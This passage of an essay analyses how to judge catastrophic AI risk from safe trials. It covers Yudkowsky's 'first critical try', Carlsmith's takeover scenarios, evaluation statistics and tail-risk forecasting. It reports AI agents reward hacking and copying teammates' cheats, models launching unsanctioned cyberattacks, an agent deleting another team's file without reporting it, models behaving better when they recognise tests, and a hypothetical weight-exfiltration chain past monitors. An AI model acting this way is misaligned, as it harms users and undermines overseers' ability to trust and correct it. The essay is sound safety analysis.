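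Risk can also fall as people learn. If the first release had a 1% chance of ruin and each later one had half the risk of the one before, the total risk across all releases would never exceed 2%. But people would have to learn from smaller failures or from theory, since they could not learn from the catastrophe itself.

### The precautionary argument from ruin

Taleb and colleagues defend a strict version of the precautionary principle on the grounds that risk accumulates. Under their version, nobody should take an action suspected of risking severe harm to the general public unless scientists are nearly certain that it is safe, and the people who want to take the action must supply the proof. They apply this rule only where harm could spread through a whole system and be irreversible.

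Taleb and colleagues argue that anyone who accepts a small risk of ruin once has the same reason to accept another, and that with enough repetitions ruin becomes practically certain. They also argue that the harm from ruin is infinite because it lasts forever. Any probability of ruin above zero then gives an infinite expected harm, which no finite benefit can outweigh. So they reject ordinary cost-benefit analysis for these risks and say that people should treat total ruin as inevitable whenever there is a genuine risk of it.

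They don't think this forbids ordinary risks. A pedestrian who misjudges a crossing doesn't cause everyone else to do the same, and other people may learn to be more careful. They also accept small-scale nuclear power because they think the harm from an accident would stay local. But they want severe limits on genetically modified crops, which can spread and crossbreed with wild plants.

The argument about repetition is strong, at least when each attempt brings a separate risk that doesn't fall quickly. It shows why a regulator shouldn't approve a long series of releases by assessing each one alone. But the arithmetic works just as well with a finite harm, and treating ruin as infinitely bad gives a one-in-a-trillion chance of it the same expected harm as a one-in-ten chance. Turning down a technology can also risk ruin, if the technology might have stopped a pandemic or some other global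 disaster. Both choices then have infinite expected harm, so expected harm gives no basis for choosing between them.

Taleb and colleagues have a partial answer. They regard the background risk from nature as practically zero, because life on Earth has survived billions of years of natural variation. This treats survival as evidence, as Thomas does, though Ćirković and colleagues say we should not. Taleb and colleagues also distrust plans to fix one danger by adding a new technology that has its own dangers, and would rather remove the source of the original danger. This is reasonable advice where removal is possible, but it helps less with dangers that people have already created and can't easily remove, such as the knowledge of how to engineer a pathogen.

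A more workable rule would be to compare the total chance of ruin under each choice, including doing nothing, and give that chance a very large but finite weight. That would preserve much of the caution, but someone would have to estimate the probabilities, which Taleb and colleagues hoped to avoid.

They can't avoid it entirely, because their rule covers only "genuine" risks, and someone has to decide which risks are genuine. The risk writer David Ropeik accepts the general reasoning about ruin but objects that the case against genetically modified crops rests largely on speculation, according to Genetic Literacy Project's *David Ropeik views Nassim Taleb’s odd views on GMOs through a precautionary lens*. He also doubts most of the studies they cite and says none of them points to ruin on the scale the principle requires.

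### Costly errors and likely errors

The irreversibility of an AI catastrophe is a good reason to demand stronger evidence before taking a risk, because a mistake would do more harm and nobody could use the results to correct it. But irreversibility doesn't make a mistake more likely. Someone who thinks an AI system will probably escape human control needs a separate argument about how the system works or how people will use it.

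Nielsen describes two calculations about nuclear weapons that show the difference. In 1946 physicists studied whether a thermonuclear explosion would ignite the nitrogen in the atmosphere, which would have killed almost everything on Earth. They correctly concluded that it would not. In 1954 the United States tested a thermonuclear bomb called Castle Bravo at Bikini Atoll in the Pacific. Its designers expected 6 megatons and got 15, because they had wrongly assumed that one form of lithium in the bomb would not react. Fallout exposed more than a thousand people to serious levels of radiation and killed some of them, though the number is disputed.

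The Castle Bravo test revealed a mistake in the lithium calculation, which weapons designers could allow for in later bombs. Far more depended on the atmosphere calculation. If the physicists had been wrong about that, no one would have survived to correct the mistake.

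## Whether safe trials tell us about the dangerous one

Nobody can safely test whether an AI system would cause a one-time catastrophe if it had the chance. Developers have to test weaker systems, or test the same system where it can do little harm, and use the results to predict what the system in question will do when a failure could not be undone. The prediction is sound only if the trials resemble the dangerous situation in whatever makes an AI system fail.

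Suppose a system passes N trials without a dangerous failure. By the 3/N rule, its failure rate under the conditions of those trials is probably below 3/N. Let d be the probability that the decisive occasion differs from the trials in some way that matters, and r the probability of failure if it does. The risk on the decisive occasion is then at most about

(1 − d) × 3/N + d × r

With 3,000 trials, a 10% chance of a difference that matters, and a 50% chance of failure if there is one, the limit is 5.1%. With three million trials it is 5.0%. More trials of the same kind reduce only the first part of the sum. To reduce the second part, developers need some other reason to think the difference is unlikely or harmless.

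Robotaxi companies face a mild version of this problem whenever they change their software, but they can watch the new version on the road and correct it. AI researchers have argued for years about how large d and r are for advanced AI, though rarely in those terms.

### Yudkowsky's argument

Eliezer Yudkowsky co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that now campaigns against building AI smarter than humanity. In June 2022 he published a long list of reasons to expect such an AI to kill everyone. The part about the first critical try runs roughly as follows:

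1. A sufficiently capable AI system could kill everyone if its goals were wrong.
2. After that failure, nobody could correct the system and try again.
3. Developers therefore have to learn how to make AI safe from systems and conditions in which failure is survivable.
4. Those systems and conditions differ from the dangerous ones in ways that matter.
5. Methods that work under easy conditions often fail when conditions change that much.

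Yudkowsky concluded that the first attempt would almost certainly fail if developers used anything like current techniques. He thought people could solve the problem in about a hundred years with unlimited retries.

Bostrom had already made the point about retries, and few people in the debate dispute it. The argument depends mainly on the fourth and fifth steps. Yudkowsky supported the fourth by arguing that some problems appear only above a certain level of ability. A model can't deceive its developers about its goals, for example, until it can work out that deception would help. If deception appears about as early as the average problem, around half of the problems will first appear after models have become able to hide them. He acknowledged that this is a guess made from ignorance, but it explains why he expects so little warning.

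Yudkowsky (2026), in *Irretrievability; or, Murphy’s Curse of Oneshotness upon ASI* (artificial superintelligence), defends the fifth step with examples from history. NASA's Viking 1 lander had worked on Mars for six years when engineers sent it a software update in November 1982 to protect its aging battery. The update accidentally overwrote the software that pointed the antenna, and they never regained contact. The engineers had planned to fix errors by sending corrections, but this error left the lander unable to receive them.

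NASA launched another probe, the Mars Observer, in 1992 and lost it 11 months later, three days before it was due to enter orbit. Investigators' best guess was that fuel and oxidizer vapors had leaked past a valve, collected in the feed lines, and exploded when the engine restarted. Engineers understood the physics and could test parts in a vacuum chamber, but no test on Earth reproduced 11 months of slow leakage in zero gravity.

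France had plenty of experience of fighting Germany, and some of it misled the French. They built the Maginot Line, a chain of border forts, using what their generals had learned in the First World War. They left a gap at the Ardennes forest because they expected a German army to need at least three days to cross it, and probably a week, giving French troops time to arrive. In May 1940 the Germans got through too quickly, and France fell.

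Yudkowsky also gives a more everyday example, which is probably closer to the AI case. Lending someone ten dollars doesn't show whether you can trust them with a billion. Even if the person hasn't changed, they can see that stealing the billion would be worth it.

These stories show that a careful first attempt can fail, but they can't show how often, because Yudkowsky chose them for their failures. Viking 1 landed successfully and kept working long after the early part of its mission, until a mistake ended it. Apollo 11 landed people on the Moon on the first attempt. Germany also had only one chance to invade France in 1940, and its plan worked. Yudkowsky would reply that engineers succeed at such projects because they understand them well and choose ones they have a good chance of completing. He thinks AI developers understand their models far less well than NASA understood space. He is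 surely right about that, and this argument is better than his examples.

### Learning something and learning enough

Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher, answered the 2022 list soon after it appeared. He agreed with much of it but accused Yudkowsky of conflating two claims: that people have to get alignment right on the first critical try, and that they can't learn anything about alignment from failures before then. Christiano expected people to learn a great deal from experiments and trial and error. Sam Marks, another alignment researcher, thought talk of a first critical try made non-critical tries seem less important than they are. He thought models might start trying to deceive people before they were any good at it, which would give researchers some chances to practice.

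Christiano developed this argument in a discussion with Gabriel Alfour, of the AI safety company Conjecture, in December 2022. Researchers can study a model that cheats to earn a higher score long before any model could seize power by the same means. If deception turned out to be a problem at all, he thought there was a better than even chance that they could study deceptive models in advance too. He suggested looking for safety methods that have no particular reason to stop working just when failure becomes catastrophic. For instance, if a method depends on understanding a model's internal workings, researchers can test that understanding on today's harmless models.

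Alfour doubted that such methods would still work outside the laboratory. A model in real use can keep notes on the internet and use other tools, so part of its reasoning may happen where a method for reading its internal workings can't detect it. Christiano agreed that a model and its tools together can reason in ways the model alone can't.

Defenders of Yudkowsky say that Christiano and Marks were answering a claim he doesn't make. He accepts that experiments teach people something, but asks whether they teach enough. In the comments on *Irretrievability*, one defender compares the mistake to someone asking whether the month's painting sales will cover the rent and a friend replying that selling paintings brings in money.

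The formula shows how both sides could be right. Suppose that, without preparation, there were a 90% chance that the decisive occasion differed in some way that mattered, and a 90% chance of failure if it did. The risk would be about 81%. If research on weaker systems halved both numbers, the risk would fall to about 20%. Researchers would have learned a huge amount, but a one in five chance of extinction would still be unacceptable.

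Marks's own version, in the same comments, is that each level of AI capability carries some chance of an irrecoverable catastrophe, and that work with less capable systems can change that chance substantially. How much it helps depends on how long people have with the weaker systems, how well they use the time, and how similar those systems are to the more capable ones. He thinks Yudkowsky's essay gives no reason to settle on a particular answer. That criticism seems fair, but nobody on Marks's side has measured how much the earlier work helps either.

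Another comment on *Irretrievability* treats both words in "first critical" as matters of degree. If ten identical space capsules have already carried astronauts safely, an eleventh flight with new astronauts is hardly a first try, whereas the first rocket to leave the atmosphere clearly was. Developers could make a try less of a first by testing under more realistic conditions, or less critical by limiting the damage a failure could do. But the commenter expects several critical tries, because each generation of AI will help to build the next. If two independent tries each had a one in three chance of failing, the chance that at least one failed would be 56%.

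### When a try becomes critical

In 2024 the philosopher Joe Carlsmith proposed a definition of a critical try. An action is a critical try with respect to an assumption if it would lead to an unacceptable failure were the assumption false. By this definition, drinking from a new bottle of water is a critical try, because the water might contain a deadly poison, but nobody worries about it because poison is so unlikely. Carlsmith thinks people should worry about the further claim that they can't learn enough about AI from similar cases with lower stakes, the way the Apollo engineers could for their missions.

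For AI, he places the critical try at the moment when a system, or group of systems, first has a "decisive strategic advantage", meaning that it would succeed if it tried to kill or disempower all humans. People are safe before that moment because AI can't take over, but afterward they are safe only if it doesn't choose to, and they might not notice that the moment has passed.

Carlsmith distinguishes four ways in which AI could have this advantage.

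| Who could take over | What makes it possible | Could people prevent the situation from arising? |
|---|---|---|
| One system alone | It needs no help from any other AI | Possibly, by keeping everyone else strong enough to stop any single system |
| Several, by coordinating | They can make and carry out a joint plan | Harder, because people may need some AI systems to hold others in check |
| Several, acting separately over a short period | Their separate grabs for power come too close together for people to respond | Hardest, because stopping the systems from communicating isn't enough |
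| Several, acting separately over a long period | Their grabs for power add up because people fail to correct them | Easier than over a short period, because people have more time to deal with each one |

The table describes what AI systems could do, not what they are likely to do. Many groups of people, including most armies, could also seize power if every member cooperated, and we rely partly on their not wanting to.

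Carlsmith thinks the world should aim never to let one system gain the advantage alone. This would require power to stay widely spread and defensive technology to keep up, which would be difficult if one system improved itself very quickly. But the obvious way to restrain a very capable AI is to use other capable AIs for defense and supervision, and together those systems might have the power that people had kept from any one of them. Preventing them from coordinating could help for a while, though Carlsmith doubts it would work against systems far more intelligent than people.

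In the two cases where AI systems act separately, the outcome depends on how fast people can respond. Suppose that an average of one AI system a year begins seizing power somewhere in the world, that these events are independent, and that people would lose control if three such systems were loose at once. If people need a year to deal with each system, the chance that at least three are loose at any moment is 8%. If they need a month, the chance is about 1 in 11,000.

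That improvement depends on the systems acting independently. Carlsmith lists reasons many systems might act around the same time without planning to. A war could make seizing power easier for all of them, or one system's attempt could prompt others to join in. Copies of one model also share any flaw in its weights.

*Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) found something like this on a small scale, in 17 experiments with six leading models and 20,111 agents. An agent is a copy of a model that carries out tasks on its own, and reward hacking means cheating to pass an automated check. Agents that rarely cheated alone usually did so after seeing a teammate cheat. When the record showed that the teammate's cheat had succeeded, 94% of them cheated. Most copied a cheat even when it was labeled "rejected". In networks of 256 agents, 44% of those with a cheating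 neighbor cheated, compared with 2% of the others.

Copying a shortcut on a programming task is very different from joining a rebellion, and the agents may just have taken the example as a sign of what was normal. But testing agents one at a time would have poorly predicted how they behaved in groups, even though the difference between the two settings was ordinary and involved no superintelligence.

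### Doubts about a decisive occasion

Some critics think there may never be a single occasion on which everything depends. In *The Case for AI Doom Rests on Three Unsettled Questions*, a review of Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Kraus (2025) sees no clear reason to expect a clean break between AIs weak enough to study safely and the first ones powerful enough to be a point of no return. If abilities grow gradually, developers can use each generation to make the next one safer, and the conditions under which a method worked on the last model will usually be only slightly different in the new one.

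Gradual progress makes each difference smaller but requires more steps. The small risks add up unless people learn enough at each step to make the next one safer, which Kraus thinks they might. Yudkowsky points out that the German army also entered France gradually, one battalion after another, but this didn't give the French time to rebuild their forts.

Kraus also objects that the book assumes society will do very little. Its main story features Sable, an AI that can solve the Riemann hypothesis, a famous problem in mathematics. Sable's developer does no real safety testing, and the world has no meaningful AI regulation. By November 2026, however, several US states had passed laws on advanced AI, and outside groups were testing new models before release. The book was too pessimistic about society's response, although laws and tests don't guarantee that people will catch the failure that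 matters.

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor go further in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). They expect AI to change the world over decades, as electricity did, because organizations adopt new tools slowly, especially where mistakes are dangerous. They distinguish an AI's capability from its power, which depends on what people let it control. They argue that an AI would have to work reliably on less important tasks before anyone put it in charge of something important, and that a system that misunderstood its instructions badly enough to cause a disaster would fail at those tasks first. They regard deception by AI as an engineering problem that developers can find and fix through testing.

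This is a good account of how a careful company adopts software. It explains why an AI that is merely incompetent would be unlikely to reach a position where it could do much harm. But for a deceptive AI, it assumes what is in dispute, that good behavior in unimportant jobs predicts good behavior in important ones. Nor does an AI always wait for permission. According to AISI's *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026), models taking cybersecurity tests had recently attacked real targets outside the tests, though their instructions were only to complete the evaluation. (AISI is the AI Security Institute, a British government body. A supply-chain attack reaches a victim through software or services that the victim relies on.)

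Those incidents also support Christiano's view. The models misbehaved early, and people survived, noticed and responded. Cotra (2026) reports in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that OpenAI and Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, both said they had slowed down part of their training to improve safety.

The philosopher Atoosa Kasirzadeh accepts that AI could cause an existential catastrophe but questions whether it would have to come from a single event. She calls an abrupt takeover by a very powerful AI a decisive risk, and distinguishes it from an accumulative risk, in which smaller harms such as manipulation, surveillance, cyberattacks and economic disruption gradually weaken institutions. Eventually, a shock that a healthier society would have survived could cause an irreversible collapse.

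An accumulative catastrophe would leave a record as it developed, so counting incidents would be more useful than it is for a sudden takeover. But the combined harm would be hard to judge, because each incident might be tolerable on its own. There might also be no obvious last chance to stop it. An accumulative catastrophe resembles Carlsmith's case of separate actions over a long period, except that the AI systems in Kasirzadeh's account don't need to be seeking power.

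Neither kind of risk rules out the other. Someone who thinks a sudden takeover is unlikely should give more attention to harm that accumulates slowly. But this belief wouldn't justify treating the results of safe tests as sufficient evidence about a takeover.

### What current tests can measure

In December 2026, the security company Gray Swan began publishing the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which gives the share of runs in which an AI agent cheated, averaged over 25 scenarios based on ordinary tasks. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra had the lowest rate, at 0.8%, and Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash had the highest, at 62.8% (Faisal, 2026, *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*).

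Cheating here includes tampering with the scoring, achieving a goal in a way that defeats its purpose, and crossing a boundary the agent should have respected. In an example Faisal describes, an agent had to free up space in file storage shared by several teams. It deleted a 9,100-megabyte file that another team was still using and finished without reporting the deletion.

The gap between the best and worst models is far too large to be luck. Over a million similar tasks, the best would cheat about 8,000 times and the worst about 628,000 times. The low rates are less precise than they look. Gray Swan runs each version of a scenario five times, giving at least 125 runs per model, but repeated runs are likely to turn out alike. If the correlation between them were 0.5, 125 runs would provide about as much information as 42 independent ones. Even a model that never cheated in those runs could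 then have a true cheating rate of about 7%.

The rates also change quickly between models. Gray Swan measured 18.6% for Google's Gemini 4 Hydrogen and 8.0% for Gemini 4 Neon, whose reports are dated six days apart. Newer models don't always behave better. In September 2026 AISI found that GPT-6 Astra carried out forbidden cyberattacks in simulations more often than GPT-5.6 Sol or GPT-5.5. A later relative, GPT-6.2 Astra, did best in Gray Swan's tests, but the two groups measured different things, so this doesn't prove that OpenAI fixed the problem. These results suggest that one release's record is weak evidence of how the next will behave.

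AISI treats its figures on cheating as lower limits because the automated monitor that reads each model's reasoning and actions can miss cheating, even after several rounds of improvement. According to The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat*, AISI also warned that the consequences could get worse even if the cheating rate stayed the same, because more capable models could do more damage and hide it better.

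None of these tests gives a model a real chance to take over anything, so they are only indirect evidence about a catastrophe. Cawley (2026), in *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems*, reports the view that cheating in small matters is a bad sign for larger ones, which seems reasonable. But good behavior in small matters doesn't show that a model would behave well in larger ones, since an AI that wanted power would have little reason to risk exposure over a shared folder. A bad result is therefore much stronger evidence than a good one.

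Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) makes a more direct argument about catastrophe. It argues that the company's models are very unlikely to have severe hidden misalignment across all their behavior, based on experience with earlier models, how Anthropic trained the current ones, and tests of their conduct. The argument from earlier models is a direct inference from safe trials to later ones. The report's listed limitations include that relevant abilities and tendencies could change suddenly as models grow, and that models may recognize tests more often than Anthropic believes.

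METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, reviewed this part of the report in October 2026 in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026). The reviewers agreed, as a best guess, that the risk of catastrophe had been low in July, but mainly because the models' capabilities were limited, not because of Anthropic's safeguards or alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and weren't confident that its methods would have detected a higher risk. Anthropic could have vetoed the review or removed parts of it, but made no redactions.

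Limited capability is a good reason to feel safe because it holds whatever the model's goals are. In Carlsmith's terms, the critical try has not yet come. But this reason weakens with every improvement in the model, and testers are finding limited capability harder to establish. In June 2026, METR (2026) tested Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks and could not find an upper limit to the model's abilities. METR still judged that Mythos 5 probably couldn't fully and reliably automate research projects lasting several weeks, but it needed information from Anthropic and the trend in earlier models to do so.

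In November, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) again agreed that the risk from the July models had been low. But METR thought it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold for speeding up AI research.

A capability limit can also disappear between one model and the next. AISI's hardest cyber range, a simulated corporate network, tests whether AI can carry out a novel attack. GPT-5.6 Sol failed every attempt, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI’s GPT-6.2 Astra Completes All 12 Tests* (2026). GPT-6 Astra succeeded 11 times before a technical fault interrupted the twelfth attempt, and GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 attempts. Anyone who had predicted from Sol's results that its successors would also fail would have been wrong.

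### When a model recognizes a test

A crash-test dummy gives good evidence about cars because a car behaves the same way with a dummy inside as with a person. The long comment on *Irretrievability* describes a spacecraft for which this isn't true. Its software contains a variable that equals 1 in every test and 0 only when live astronauts are aboard. Many other calculations depend on that variable, and the engineers can't read the code. They could run any number of successful tests and still know very little about the first flight with a crew.

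An AI model that can tell a test from real use poses a similar problem. It might behave well in tests because it is hiding its goals, or only because training taught it to be cautious in such situations. Either way, the test measures only how the model behaves when it recognizes a test, so the developer still doesn't know how it behaves the rest of the time.

There is some direct evidence that this has begun. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, November 2026) tested two Anthropic models on a task designed to tempt them into cheating. Some prompts began with an extra line stating that the task was part of a benchmark of agent behavior.

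| Model | Cheating rate without the line | Cheating rate with the line |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 57% | 53% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 34% | 7% |

The line made little difference to the older model but removed about four-fifths of the newer one's cheating. If Fable 5.2 recognized a test on its own and responded the same way, a developer would measure a cheating rate of 7% when the rate in real use was 34%.

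peralice calls the result very tentative, since it comes from a couple of days' work and a single added sentence. The experiment also shows what the model does when someone tells it about a test, not how often it notices one for itself. And it may have read the line as a hint to follow the rules, much as a person might drive more carefully after passing a sign about speed cameras.

However, other results in the same post make recognition more plausible. On a set of tasks built to tempt models to cheat, Fable 5.2 cheated in about 10% of runs, compared with about 30% for the next best model, and almost never cheated on most of the tasks. Yet it did cheat on an ordinary programming task whose scoring had an unintended flaw. It also misreported some of its solutions so convincingly that peralice at first thought the automated graders had flagged them by mistake. The low rate of cheating on the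 tempting tasks could mean either that Fable 5.2 is more honest than its predecessors or that it is better at spotting a trap.

Gray Swan keeps its test questions private so that developers can't train on them, even by accident. This prevents a model from memorizing the answers, but the model could still notice that a situation looks artificial. Cotra similarly worries that it is hard to tell from the alignment benchmarks companies report whether training has made the models safer or has taught them to do well on the benchmarks.

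A Bayesian calculation shows how quickly a clean test record can become worthless as evidence of safety when a model can recognize tests. Suppose a developer thinks there is a 10% chance that a model is deceptive. Suppose also that a deceptive model always behaves well when it recognizes a test and misbehaves half the time when it doesn't, while an honest model always behaves well. The table gives the probability that the model is deceptive after it passes every test, assuming it recognizes each test independently of the others.

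| Chance of recognizing each test | After 20 tests | After 200 tests |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | about 1 in 10 million | practically zero |
| 90% | 3.8% | about 1 in 260,000 |
| 99% | 9.1% | 3.9% |
| 100% | 10% | 10% |

The bottom row corresponds to the spacecraft with the hidden variable, where no amount of testing helps. The rows above it are probably too optimistic, because recognition is unlikely to be independent across tests. If all 200 tests share the same giveaway, such as a made-up company name, a model that notices it once will probably notice it every time. Making tests harder to recognize can therefore help more than running more of them. Even if recognition were independent, reducing its rate from 99% to 90% would help about as much as running ten times as many tests.

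## Estimating a catastrophe that has never happened

Anyone deciding whether to release an AI system needs to estimate how likely a catastrophe is, even though there are no past catastrophes to count. Engineers have had the same problem with reactors and spacecraft. They extrapolate from near misses, multiply the probabilities of the steps that would lead to disaster, or ask experts. Researchers have now tried all three methods on AI.

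### From near misses to crashes

Extreme value theory is a branch of statistics for estimating how often a quantity will exceed the highest level on record. *On Safety Validation of Automated Driving Systems using Extreme Value Theory* (Åsljung, 2017) explains it with the example of sea defenses. Engineers may have only ten years of sea-level measurements and need a barrier that will hold for a hundred, so they fit a curve to the highest levels they have and extend it to higher levels.

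Åsljung does the same with cars. He starts from a record of driving, which need not contain any collisions, and takes four steps:

1. Choose a measure of threat that the car's sensors can calculate at every moment, with a known value at which a collision happens or becomes unavoidable.
2. Set a high threshold u and keep only the peaks above it.
3. Fit a curve, the generalized Pareto distribution, to those peaks.
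4. Extend the curve to the value that means a collision, and read off how often the car should reach it.

If the measure passes the threshold ζ times per million kilometers, it should pass a higher value x at a rate of

ζ × (1 + ξ(x − u)/σ)^(−1/ξ)

Here σ sets the scale of the peaks and ξ sets the shape of the tail. A positive ξ gives a heavy tail like the earlier Pareto example, zero gives an exponential tail, and a negative ξ gives a tail that stops at some maximum.

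One such measure divides the braking a car needs to avoid a collision by the braking it is capable of. At a value of 1, the driver can no longer stop in time. Suppose a car passes 0.5 on this measure 200 times in a million kilometers, and σ is 0.1.

| Shape of the tail (ξ) | Expected collisions per million kilometers |
|---|---|
| −0.1 | 0.2 |
| 0 | 1.3 |
| 0.1 | 3.5 |

Two hundred near misses are too few to tell these shapes apart reliably, so the estimate could be wrong by a factor of ten or more even if the rest of the method is right.

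Åsljung and Fredriksson (2017), in *Using Extreme Value Theory for Vehicle Level Safety Validation*, found that the choice of measure also significantly changed the conclusions. Measures of how close the car came to the point where a collision was unavoidable worked better than time to collision, the number of seconds until impact if nobody changes what they are doing.

The best evidence for the method comes from a field test of 250,000 kilometers with human drivers. By the 3/N rule, that distance without a collision would show only that the rate was below about 12 per million kilometers. In *Validation of Collision Frequency Estimation Using Extreme Value Theory*, Åsljung used the near misses to get a much more specific estimate, which was reasonable compared with national statistics for rear-end crashes. However, when he raised the threshold and fitted the curve to only the few most extreme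 events, the drivers looked significantly better than average. He attributes this to their being trained test drivers. That may be right, but if the estimate depends on the threshold, it is easy to find an explanation for either result.

Researchers still use the method. In *Vehicle-Level Safety Validation of AD/ADAS Systems via Extreme Value Analysis*, Wu, Rahrovani and colleagues (2026) applied it to field data from Volvo cars and chose the threshold more systematically. *From Roadside Sensing to Risk-Informed Safety Control* (2026) describes work by Anis and colleagues, who used the sensors of automated vehicles to estimate crash risk on main roads in San Francisco, Phoenix and Los Angeles. *Improving Crash Frequency Prediction from Simulated Traffic Conflicts* (2026) reports that earlier studies found extreme value methods predict crash frequency more accurately than regression on past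 crashes.

All of this assumes that a crash is a near miss that went further. Orsini quotes the traffic researcher Tarko, who calls such conflicts "precursors of crashes and not alternative outcomes." The assumption fits tailgating, where the gap has to become dangerously small before it becomes zero, but not a car whose camera can't recognize an overturned truck. Such a car would drive into the truck without braking, and because the threat measure relies on the same sensors, the record might show no danger until the impact. Åsljung studied only rear-end collisions and human drivers, and he lists sensor errors among the problems that still need work.

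### Forecasting a model's rarest answers

A chatbot's developer can test far fewer prompts than its users will send. Suppose one prompt in a hundred million makes a model likely to give a dangerous answer. A test of a million prompts would probably include none of these, but ten billion prompts from users would include about a hundred.

*Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong et al., 2025), written mostly by Anthropic researchers, presents a way to measure near misses in a language model's text. The model picks its words partly at random, so the same question might get 9,999 refusals and one harmful answer. The probability of a harmful answer, p, shows how close the question came to causing a failure, even if the model refused every time anyone asked.

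Jones and colleagues convert each p into a score

ψ = −ln(−ln p)

They then assume that, among the riskiest questions, the score rises in a straight line with the logarithm of how rare the question is. If only one question in n has a score above ψ(n), then

ln(1/n) = a × ψ(n) + b

The developer scores a test set of perhaps 1,000 questions, uses the ten highest scores to find a and b, and extends the line to the number of questions that users will ask. The developer then converts the forecast score back into a probability using p = e^(−e^(−ψ)).

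For example, suppose one test question in 100 has at least a 1 in a million chance of getting a harmful answer, and one in 1,000 has at least a 1 in 10,000 chance. The line through those two points gives the other rows of this table.

| Number of questions | Typical chance of a harmful answer to the riskiest one |
|---|---|
| 100 (measured) | 1 in 1,000,000 |
| 1,000 (measured) | 1 in 10,000 |
| 10,000 (forecast) | 1 in 460 |
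| 100,000 (forecast) | 1 in 60 |
| 1,000,000 (forecast) | 1 in 15 |

The less risky questions also contribute to the overall risk. If question i has probability pᵢ of getting a harmful answer, the chance that at least one question gets one is 1 minus the product of all the (1 − pᵢ). Jones and colleagues found that this chance can be high even when no single question is likely to get a harmful answer.

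They tested the method on requests for instructions to make 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. In most of these tests they measured the probability of one particular harmful sentence, because that takes little computation. Forecasts for the riskiest question were within a factor of ten of the truth 72% of the time, and 86% of the time when the forecast was from 900 questions to 90,000. But the average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude, or about fifty-fold, so some of the remaining forecasts must have been wrong by a factor of thousands. The method underestimated the risk 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fitted a log-normal curve to all the scores.

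In a more realistic test, the researchers sampled many answers to each question and checked for a keyword that signaled useful instructions. In 75% of cases, the forecasts correctly predicted whether the riskiest question would produce the keyword more than half the time. The researchers also forecast how often a model would choose power-seeking or self-preserving answers to multiple-choice questions, with an average error of 5 percentage points for the worst case.

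These are good results for a method that needs no actual failures. However, Jones and colleagues extrapolated by a factor of a thousand at most, and real use can be millions of times larger than a test. They also drew the test questions and the later questions from the same source, but people trying to misuse a model change their questions when the old ones stop working.

The forecast depends on the line staying straight far beyond the test data, and on the test set including the kinds of question that turn out to be most dangerous. In *Training Agents to Fail Predictably*, Schwarzer and Niekum (2026) examined what happens when these conditions fail. Using real prompts that users had sent to chatbots and that a filter had marked as toxic, they forecast the highest chance that a reply would begin with an offensive word. The forecast was too low for all eleven models, in one example by a factor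 of about 60.

A rare kind of prompt causes the worst errors. In one of Schwarzer and Niekum's experiments, a model had to keep a password secret, and 0.32% of the prompts were optimized attacks. A test set of 44 prompts usually contained no attacks, while a deployment set of 891 nearly always contained at least one. Fitting a better curve would not have helped, because ordinary prompts carried little information about how the model would respond to the attacks.

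Schwarzer and Niekum therefore trained the model so that its worst scores fell closer to the line. This reduced the squared forecast error in the password experiment by a factor of about 60 and made leaks much rarer. They acknowledge, however, that a model might learn to lower its risk score without becoming safer. Their training also needed examples of the rare attacks, so it doesn't solve the problem of attacks that nobody has thought of.

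In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) estimated p with 10 to 20 times fewer samples by sampling answers from a deliberately unsafe version of a model and reweighting them to match the original. They also found that p can depend heavily on how a question is worded. One model had about a 1 in 8 million chance of answering a question on the best way to spread xenophobic attitudes, but a 28% chance after another AI reworded the question without trying to get around the model's safeguards.

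Angell and colleagues still found that they could forecast the worst case among unseen questions. But they split their reworded questions at random, so the test set and the unseen set could both contain versions of the same question, and the unseen set was only about twice as large. For both reasons, their forecast was much easier than one about new questions from millions of users.

Even a perfect forecast of this kind gives only the probability of a dangerous answer, and several more things would have to happen for that answer to lead to a catastrophe. Such forecasts also can't account for a model that behaves differently when it recognizes a test.

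### Multiplying the steps

An event tree is a diagram that starts with something going wrong and branches at each safeguard, depending on whether the safeguard works. The analyst multiplies the frequency of the first event by the probability of each branch along a path to get the frequency of the outcome at the end of that path.

Suppose AI agents at a company try to copy their own weights to an outside computer 10 times a year. A monitor misses one attempt in 10, the network then fails to block one transfer in 100, and staff fail to recover one copy in 10 before it can do harm.

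| Outcome | Times a year |
|---|---|
| The monitor catches the attempt | 9 |
| The monitor misses it, but the network blocks the transfer | 0.99 |
| Both fail, but staff recover the copy | 0.009 |
| All three fail | 0.001 |

The company would expect to lose control of a copy once in a thousand years. Nobody had to observe such a loss to calculate this, and each of the three probabilities is large enough to test.

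The calculation leaves out any branch that nobody has listed. Suppose that in one attempt in 1,000 the agent has an administrator's password that defeats all three safeguards. This adds 0.01 losses a year and makes the total eleven times as high. The beta-factor model described earlier allows for common causes like this, but someone has to think of them or at least guess how often they occur.

For cars, the numbers can come from ordinary driving. Popov, Strigini and colleagues (2025), in *Stochastic Modeling of Road Hazards on Intersections*, modeled how a road hazard leads to an accident. The car may detect the hazard in time, detect it late or overlook it, and some hazards go away by themselves. Popov and colleagues used recordings of human driving to estimate how often hazards arise, and an earlier paper of theirs showed how to estimate detection failures from public data. All of these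 events happen often enough to be counted. The model includes only hazards that call for braking, so it leaves out accidents that start in other ways.

### What happened to the reactor estimates

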